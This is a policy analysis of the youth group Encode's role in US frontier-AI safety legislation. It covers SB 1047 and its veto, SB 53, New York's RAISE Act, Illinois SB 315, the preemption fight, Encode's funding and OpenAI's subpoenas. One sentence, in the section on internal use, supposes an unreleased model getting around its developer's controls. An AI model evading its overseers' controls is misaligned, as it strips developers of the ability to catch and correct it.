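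The April list of supporters also includes two campus groups, Harvard's AISST and MIT's MAIA, which publicly supported the bill while it was before a committee. There is no sign that Encode recruited them or that they did more than add their names.

### The opponents' case and the sponsors' replies

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The committee had already listed nine business associations as opponents in April. Their arguments concerned liability, models that anyone can download, small companies, and whether a state should regulate AI at all.

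Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the committee that the bill would require developers to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm done by other people who used their models. It called the threats imaginary. Committee staff replied that industry leaders had warned of such threats, and quoted the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill.

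Wiener and the sponsors argued that the bill's duties were based on what leading companies already did or had promised to do. In their article, which Encode reprinted in *In the News*, Revanur and George compared an AI model to an electric car, whose manufacturer has to test whether the battery might explode and can fairly be held responsible if it fails to.

The comparison makes sense, but engineers know much more about testing batteries than about testing whether a model will help a terrorist. A developer could do its best and still not know whether a court would find its care reasonable. The final bill listed factors for a court to consider, such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, but none of these factors was conclusive. However, California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary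 care. SB 1047 mainly added specific duties and let the state act before anyone was hurt.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then run the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Under SB 1047, a company that released such a model might have been held responsible for what strangers did with it. Chamber of Progress wanted policy to encourage both "open and closed" models.

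The final text addressed some of this. The shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, so a company wasn't in breach when someone else downloaded its model. Anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new model, with their own duties. The text also reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community.

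Cheaper modifications were still a problem for developers, who had to test how people might change a model and couldn't publish its weights if the remaining risk was unreasonable. These requirements are easier to meet when the model stays on the company's own servers, where the company can monitor users and fix mistakes. Opponents were right that the bill would have made it legally riskier to publish the weights of the largest models, though supporters could reply that publishing them is more dangerous. The drafting helped neither side, because the definition of a "derivative" of a covered model, read literally, leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the ones an individual criminal is most likely to make.

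Chamber of Progress warned in its March 2024 letter to the Judiciary Committee, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". It expected the rules to favour the largest existing models and anything built on them, leaving fewer new competitors. Wiener replied that only a handful of developers would have any new duties. Most start-ups use somebody else's model and would have had none.

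This was the sponsors' strongest reply once the $100 million threshold was in the bill. A company that can spend that much on computing power can also afford an auditor. Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing its best models, so the bill's effect on small companies depended partly on its disputed effect on open-weight releases. Some companies also threatened to leave California. Revanur and George quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissing such threats as "bluster".

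The California Chamber of Commerce told its members after the first hearing that Washington was already dealing with the subject. Other business associations feared a patchwork of inconsistent state laws and pointed to President Biden's executive order and NIST's work on standards for testing large models. Wiener answered that he doubted Congress and the White House would act together, and Gandhi's letter made the same point more bluntly.

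The bill would have required developers to consider federal guidance, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it. But it would have added duties that Biden's order didn't contain, including compulsory audits. Trump revoked the order less than four months after the veto, which strengthened the sponsors' case.

Both sides also claimed to speak for the public. The sponsors' press release said 77% of California voters supported the bill. The *Guardian* opinion piece that Encode reprinted cites six statewide polls with strong majorities in favour, but acknowledges that sympathetic groups had commissioned or conducted them. When one of these pollsters worked with an opponent of the bill on the arguments against it, support was still 62%, though most respondents had probably never thought about computing thresholds before the poll.

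### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the sponsors that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected the opponents' argument that regulation was a federal responsibility. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

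He first argued that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would indeed have left such models out. At the prices in the earlier example, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million. However dangerous the model was, a company that had trained nothing larger wouldn't have needed a protocol or an audit, and the whistleblower rules wouldn't have applied to it. The state could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the model would still have cost far less than the $100 million threshold. But this gap is a better reason to add a second law for specialised models than to have no law for large ones.

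Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The bill did regulate models rather than their uses, so a company whose covered model only suggested recipes would have needed the same protocol as one that sold its model to hospitals.

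But a user can get recipes from a general model today and ask the same model about viruses tomorrow. Rules for particular uses wouldn't cover someone who secretly wanted a weapon. Newsom's criteria are better suited to present harms, such as an algorithm that wrongly keeps a defendant in jail, than to the harms SB 1047 addressed. In his message, he also treats size and actual risk as alternative bases for regulation, but the bill used both. Developers of large models had to run tests, and the risk they found determined whether they could release the model.

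The lack of evidence was a third reason. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading researchers had helped write it. But expert support isn't data, and by Encode's own account in April, no public model had reached the size in question, so the legislature was acting on forecasts. The bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by making companies run tests and record how they did it.

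Finally, Newsom wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. This was his weakest point, because the bill required developers to review their protocols every year and, from 2027, required the state to update the computing thresholds every year. Only the fixed dollar amounts were hard to adapt.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message for doing both too little and too much. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that covered dangerous uses of any model and left harmless uses alone. But he didn't explain how such a law would identify dangerous uses in advance. Wiener also said the governor's office hadn't raised these concerns while there was still time to amend the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, on a new approach.

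Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his only ones. According to the *Guardian* piece, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists with close ties to him, and Pelosi's opposition was probably decisive. The article's author openly favoured the bill and doesn't show that the lobbying or Pelosi's opposition changed Newsom's mind.

### Did the sponsors' youth make a difference?

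Encode was the only youth organisation among the bill's three sponsors, but there is no good evidence that this changed a legislator's vote. Neither its letter to the Judiciary Committee, as quoted in the staff analysis, nor Newsom's veto message mentions young people. After the veto, Wiener praised "youth activists" for speaking up, along with Hollywood and women's groups, but he didn't credit the activists with any votes or changes to the text. Student campaigners received much more specific credit for changing the Kids Online Safety Act.

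The effect on news coverage is no clearer. The *Guardian* piece described Encode as a "youth tech advocacy group", but quoted Gandhi on the divide between Silicon Valley and ordinary people. The *Los Angeles Times* named Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams in a headline. Revanur, who had been in TIME and Politico the year before, was newsworthy partly because of her age, which may have helped her publish articles or meet legislators. But when she and a television actor wrote an article in September to persuade Newsom, they argued from car safety and weapons risks and did not mention that she was still a student.

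## Which laws passed after the veto, and how much of the credit is Encode's?

Three states have passed laws on frontier models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's independent audits begin a year later. Encode co-sponsored the California law and says it also worked on the other two. It belongs to a coalition that has so far kept Congress from overriding the three laws.

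### Three laws from one template

Wiener wrote SB 53 as a narrower successor to SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the final Senate vote as 29–8. SB 1047 had received 48 votes in favour in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate, so legislators were about as willing to regulate in 2024 as in 2025, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

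SB 53 relies on disclosure. The full text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, and protects model weights from theft. The developer must follow its framework and, when it releases a model, publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

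The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before a release, a committee will review every test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. California can fine the company for skipping the review, but not because the committee was too lenient. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of the company's framework.

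New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, also reported pressure from the technology industry.

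Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original text with one much like California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

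Illinois also started from California's definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and of some fine-tuned models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California; exempts academic research | Same thresholds as California |
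| What they publish | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
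| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle safety risks | No new protections | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |
| Start | 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

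The fines in the three new laws are much smaller than SB 1047's. For the $278 million model in the earlier example, a serious first violation could have cost the developer about $28 million under SB 1047. The maximum under any of the new laws is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to have the full set of duties.

The new laws do close one gap. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so it covers the second company in that example, whose $83 million model would have been exempt from SB 1047. But a company that has raised billions from investors still counts as small if it sells very little. It must publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents, yet SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

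A short deadline for reporting incidents is also less useful if few incidents count. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model even if no harm followed. SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois senate passed, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines reportable incidents the same way.

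Illinois's audits are similarly limited. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The auditor reports on whether the company has done what the law requires, which largely means following its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass, but an audit should catch a company that publishes careful procedures and ignores them, which outsiders would struggle to discover in California.

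### Encode's role in the three states

Encode's role is best documented in California, where the official analysis lists it as a sponsor. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode took part in many of the negotiations on SB 53, as it had on SB 1047. For New York, she credited the bill's authors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, with leading the work. She said California's law had made Encode's job easier in New York and Illinois, but she didn't describe its work there or name a clause it had changed in either state. She also said outside groups elsewhere don't usually get the access that co-sponsors have in California.

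In Illinois, the companies' position may have mattered more. OpenAI supported the bill, including its audit requirement, although it had opposed compulsory audits when California considered SB 53. Revanur said she wouldn't "overclaim" credit for this change. She thought OpenAI's own employees had probably pressed for it, and that outside criticism and the failure of the company's earlier strategy had also contributed.

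Encode is now also trying to ensure that the offices enforcing these laws have enough money and experts. California's Department of Justice estimated that its work on SB 53 would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't do the work without extra funding. A regulator without technical staff might also learn little from the risk summaries the law requires.

### Would SB 53 have passed without Encode?

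Qureshi put the sceptical case to Revanur in the same interview. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, and it came after new AI models had alarmed more people. A sceptic could conclude that SB 53 would have passed anyway.

The record supports much of this. The Senate Rules Committee calls SB 53 a "narrower, transparency-focused approach". In its letter of support, the Secure AI Project told legislators that the new duties were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. That argument was a good way to win votes, but it also implies that the law would change little at companies that were already careful. At those companies, its main effect is to make their promises enforceable.

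Revanur accepted that the mood had changed. Legislators in Sacramento already felt "some ambient anxiety" about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Newsom's expert commission had also proposed measures he could accept. Its final report in June 2025 called for incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protections and more openness about safety practices. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the commission. The state Senate had voted 37–0 for SB 53 in May, before the report came out. But the committee's analysis lists the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents among the changes made later in the Assembly, so the bill the Senate passed apparently lacked its most important requirements.

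Revanur agreed that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", but said that much of what made it easier came from the SB 1047 campaign. That campaign had built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and had given legislators some familiarity with the subject. It had also led Newsom to set up the commission.

She is right about the commission. Wiener's office also traced it to the veto. Without SB 1047, there would have been no bill to replace and much less reason to ask for a report. This is a good argument for the influence of SB 1047, but not specifically for that of Encode, which was one of the bill's three sponsors.

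A group's counterfactual effect can also differ greatly from its share of the work. If Encode and two other sponsors each spent 500 hours on a bill, and the other two would have done Encode's share without it, then Encode did a third of the work but made no difference to the result. If the bill needed a union's support and only Encode could have won it, the law would not have passed without Encode. The published accounts of SB 53 identify no essential supporter or vote that only Encode could have won.

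Revanur thinks some bill might well have passed without experienced safety advocates, but that it would have differed in important ways. Her best example is the duties concerning models that a company uses but hasn't released.

### Who kept internal use in the bill?

A developer may use a new model for months before selling it, perhaps to write software or help train its successor. A law that applied only after release would miss anything that went wrong in that time, including a model that got around its developer's controls. Revanur said companies wanted to remove SB 53's provisions on internal use, and that these survived "primarily" because she and her colleagues negotiated hard.

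The text is consistent with her account. The Secure AI Project's letter evidently describes an earlier version, in which companies report incidents to the attorney general; under the final law, they report to the Office of Emergency Services. The earlier version already required developers to manage the risks of internal use. The final law keeps this requirement in the framework and adds a confidential way for companies to submit summaries. Other parts became weaker. The earlier version let the attorney general update which developers the law covered, whereas the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes.

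The letter also says the rules on internal use "directly mirror" recommendations in the governor's report, so Encode probably didn't introduce the idea, though it may have kept the rules from being deleted. This similarity would have made the rules easier to defend, because companies that wanted them removed had to argue against Newsom's own experts.

Revanur was also wrong to say that the law created a secure channel for employees to warn the state about internal models. The new confidential channel is for companies. Employees can complain to the attorney general through a hotline that already existed, and SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. That protection is valuable, but it doesn't cover an engineer who works on something else and notices the same danger.

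Neither Wiener nor the companies seem to have said publicly who wanted the provisions removed or what kept them in the bill. Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on the bill, should know, but now works for Encode and so isn't an independent witness. Revanur's claim is plausible and more specific than anything Encode has said about SB 1047. A dated draft showing a company's proposed deletion, or confirmation from one of the company's lobbyists, would make it much stronger.

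### Did California set the standard too low?

Qureshi also asked whether a weak first law might do harm, since other states and Congress could treat it as sufficient. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York gives some support to the worry. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill, and Governor Hochul replaced most of it with California's text. SB 53 gave her a ready alternative that large companies already had to follow. But without that milder model, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in California the year before.

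Revanur pointed to Illinois, whose legislature had approved compulsory audits just before the interview. She argued that governors and legislators are more comfortable acting once another state has gone first and its governor has received credit. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill with the same title as SB 315, shows how closely Illinois followed California at first. It even proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Illinois then added audits, a requirement that Encode and its allies had given up in California.

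The template has also appealed to at least one Republican, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia. His bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Revanur is right that later states can go further, but so far they have only in some respects. Illinois made it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, and New York and Illinois shortened the deadline for reporting incidents. None of the three states has enacted SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Revanur thinks even the Illinois law leaves much to improve.

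### The fight over preemption

A federal statute could override all these laws. In 2025, supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

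An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the privacy organisation EPIC argued at the time, but it can put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

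The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter against it from more than 130 organisations. The Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* names the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance among the signatories, but not Encode.

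The two representatives introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covered developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in the three state laws. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. If it had become law, it would probably have prevented other states from copying Illinois's audits.

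### An unusual coalition

Revanur described the opponents of preemption as "extremely strange bedfellows". They include conservatives who worry about the family, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Nashville singers, Hollywood actors and AI safety organisations. Each group has its own state laws to protect. Singers want rules against copying their voices, parents want limits on chatbots for children, and Encode wants to keep SB 53. A broad moratorium threatened all of these laws, so the groups could oppose it together without agreeing on what Congress should do instead.

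Encode's part is coordination. Revanur said that Adam Billen, one of its leaders, runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies, and she shared the credit with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group. She argued that some members wouldn't have found each other without this work. Members who trust Encode also call to ask about a sentence in a bill before objecting to it. When a partner wants support for a child-safety bill, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, first checks how it would affect free speech.

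The effect of the calls is hard to measure, partly because other groups organised the most visible joint actions. These were Demand Progress's letter and a petition with over 25,000 signatures, which MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, credits to a coalition including ARI, Demand Progress and Public Citizen. The 99–1 vote is also weak evidence of any one group's influence, because senators who might have supported a moratorium had no reason to stay with it once it was clearly losing. More useful evidence would be which senators changed their minds earlier and who had spoken to them.

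The FRONTIER Act tested the coalition harder than the moratorium did. It did not affect protections for minors or generally applicable laws, which might have satisfied parents' groups and left the safety organisations to fight alone. Revanur had said in the interview, before the bill was introduced, that the other side hadn't offered anything that would make a key part of the coalition leave.

At least some of the child-safety and conservative groups stayed. Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate on September 16 in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Encode signed it, along with the Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. Bores, who wrote New York's law, signed as an individual. The signatories cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory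 independent audits. They also wanted states to be able to set stricter rules than any federal law.

The letter's demands went much further than SB 53. The coalition's members had moved from defending state laws that mainly require disclosure to demanding federal standards closer to SB 1047's. But signing a letter is much easier than passing a statute, and the signatories didn't have to agree on what the standards would require.

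### Is the patchwork a real problem?

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive, particularly for small businesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using the group's own assumptions, its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

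Frontier developers can reconcile the three existing laws fairly easily. The laws share their main thresholds, and a company can meet all the incident deadlines by following the shortest one. Illinois's law lets developers comply through a federal standard that requires equally strict audits and incident reports. Supporters of state laws also accept the case for uniformity when it suits them. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's law likewise lets only the state regulate frontier models.

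CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives a better example from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter law. The argument for uniform rules is therefore stronger for some of the child-safety laws that Encode's allies defend than for the frontier AI laws that Encode helped to write.

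### Congress after the November elections

In September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but still expected slow progress, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026), an NPR report. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the November 3 elections, in which Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new members take their seats in January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but many may have been thinking of electricity bills and local construction, not catastrophic risk.

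The most important change for state laws came on November 19, when Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal law would override a state's 30-day deadline. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that the new version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

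This is close to what Encode and the other signatories had asked the Senate for two months earlier. But Trahan's party had won an election in between, and she had already heard objections from 130 other organisations. She may also have concluded that a Democratic House wouldn't pass the original bill. As with SB 53, Encode got much of what it wanted while political opinion was moving in the same direction.

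A floor could still lead to disputes. Two deadlines are easy to compare, but it is much harder to decide whether a yearly audit of a company's procedures protects people better than a government test of each model. Trahan hadn't published the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear who would decide. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would preserve much of what the coalition is defending, but it could leave states unable to strengthen laws like SB 53.

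By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted preemption or a federal frontier law. Most of its activity after the elections concerned other AI subjects. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on data centres' energy costs, and members of both parties tried to add chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen House members also joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation.

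The new majorities can't pass Trahan's bill on their own. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump, who has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, could veto whatever passes.

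## Who pays for youth AI advocacy, and how independent is it?

Foundations and individual donors fund Encode, and some of the foundations get their money from rich technology investors. Encode names its main funders but doesn't say how much each gives. OpenAI cited this omission in 2025 after demanding documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Calvin called the demands intimidation.

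### What is known about Encode's money

InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups run by a conservative research centre, lists the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, as Encode's main early funder but gives no amount. In October 2023 Encode was still a project of Future Incubator, which handles money for youth activist groups. Such a project usually has no tax return of its own, so its income appears only in its sponsor's total.

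The largest grant of known size came from the Future of Life Institute, Encode's partner in the 2023 licensing proposal. The institute's *Encode* (2025) lists $250,000 for "general support", and its *2024 Grants* dates the grant to 2024. Encode also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder. The fund's 2025 round allocated money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists $50,000 and $170,000 beside Encode's name, but Encode did not necessarily receive either amount, because the page covers opportunities for further funding.

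| Period | Funders named | Amounts known |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not named | One grant of $5,000 |
| Up to October 2023 | Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, We Are Family Foundation, Princeton Prize in Race Relations | None |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Unclear |
| 2026 list, dates of grants not given | The two funders above, Heising-Simons Foundation, Archewell Foundation, Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, America's Promise Alliance, We Are Family Foundation | None |

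None of these sources gives Encode's total income or spending for any year. A tax return would show the totals, but public copies of nonprofits' returns usually leave out donors' names.

Encode's federal lobbying reports cover only a small part of its spending. Encode AI Corporation (2025) reported $50,000 in expenses in its July filing. Congress.wiki, which compiles such reports, lists a total of $90,000 across three filings. These reports leave out lobbying in the states, where Encode has had most of its success.

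Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025. If each cost about $120,000 a year, the Future of Life Institute's $250,000 grant would have paid all three for about eight months. By July 2026 Encode had ten staff, and the same grant would have paid them for only two and a half months. Encode must therefore have found other money by then, but it is unknown how many donors it depends on.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

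Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it. In late 2024 he asked a federal court to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit. Encode supported that part of his request in an amicus brief, which offers the judge arguments from someone outside the case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) bears a court stamp dated December 27, 2024, one day after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Encode's press release (2024) gives the date as December 29, and Revanur later told 80,000 Hours that it was early 2025.

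OpenAI wanted to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Encode argued that those directors would owe the public no legal duty, while OpenAI's nonprofit board had to put its charitable mission first. For example, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Encode doubted that a company seeking a return for investors could legally keep that promise.

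Encode also told the court that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief, and that no party's lawyers had written any of it. That statement covers only the brief, so it doesn't show who paid Encode's salaries.

The court accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because she considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she still acknowledged the public interest at stake. That was Encode's main argument, though others made it too.

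### What the subpoenas demanded

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which lawyers can send even to people outside a lawsuit. OpenAI served one on Encode and then one on Calvin in early August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

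Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted them (thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*). Mowshowitz was not a neutral observer, since he strongly supported Encode in the dispute and had been an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. However, the text of the requests came from OpenAI.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk or his possible allies? |
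|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Documents on coordination or communication with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on donations from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
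| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | No |
| 8 | Documents on any link between Musk and an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | All documents on a February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No, but limited to takeovers |

Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The requests don't mention those groups, but the seventh would have covered anything he had written to them about SB 53.

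Encode objected in writing and gave OpenAI no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had communicated civilly, that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused other requests, and that the period for collecting evidence had ended. Neither man mentioned OpenAI asking a judge to enforce the demands. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in collecting evidence, but that criticism was not a ruling on Encode's subpoenas.

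### Calvin's accusation and OpenAI's reply

The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September, but Calvin waited until October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, to give his full account on X. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he hadn't wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He was also annoyed that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had said the company "worked to improve" the bill.

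During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important requirements.

Calvin wrote that he believed OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. He said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that they had never spoken. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his career by commenting, but that "this doesn't seem great".

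Kwon answered that Encode had quickly filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine step and said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Asked about the request for "all" documents on SB 53, he said lawyers normally start with broad wording and narrow it through negotiation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. Revanur says OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition but was still lobbying against the bill.

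### Was it intimidation?

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who was suing the company and had tried to buy it in February 2025. Encode had chosen to take a position in the lawsuit. It also had a possible, though remote, financial link to Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The institute later gave Encode $250,000. A lawyer could reasonably ask about this, although a gift made a decade earlier to another organisation is poor evidence of coordination.

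Looking for coordination with Musk doesn't explain everything OpenAI requested. It could have asked only about his involvement in Encode's work on SB 53, but it asked for everything Encode had on the bill, which would regulate OpenAI, while the two were on opposite sides of the negotiations. Revanur said Encode had to worry that its conversations with legislators might leak, and took precautions it hadn't planned for. A broad request has these effects even if lawyers intend to narrow it later.

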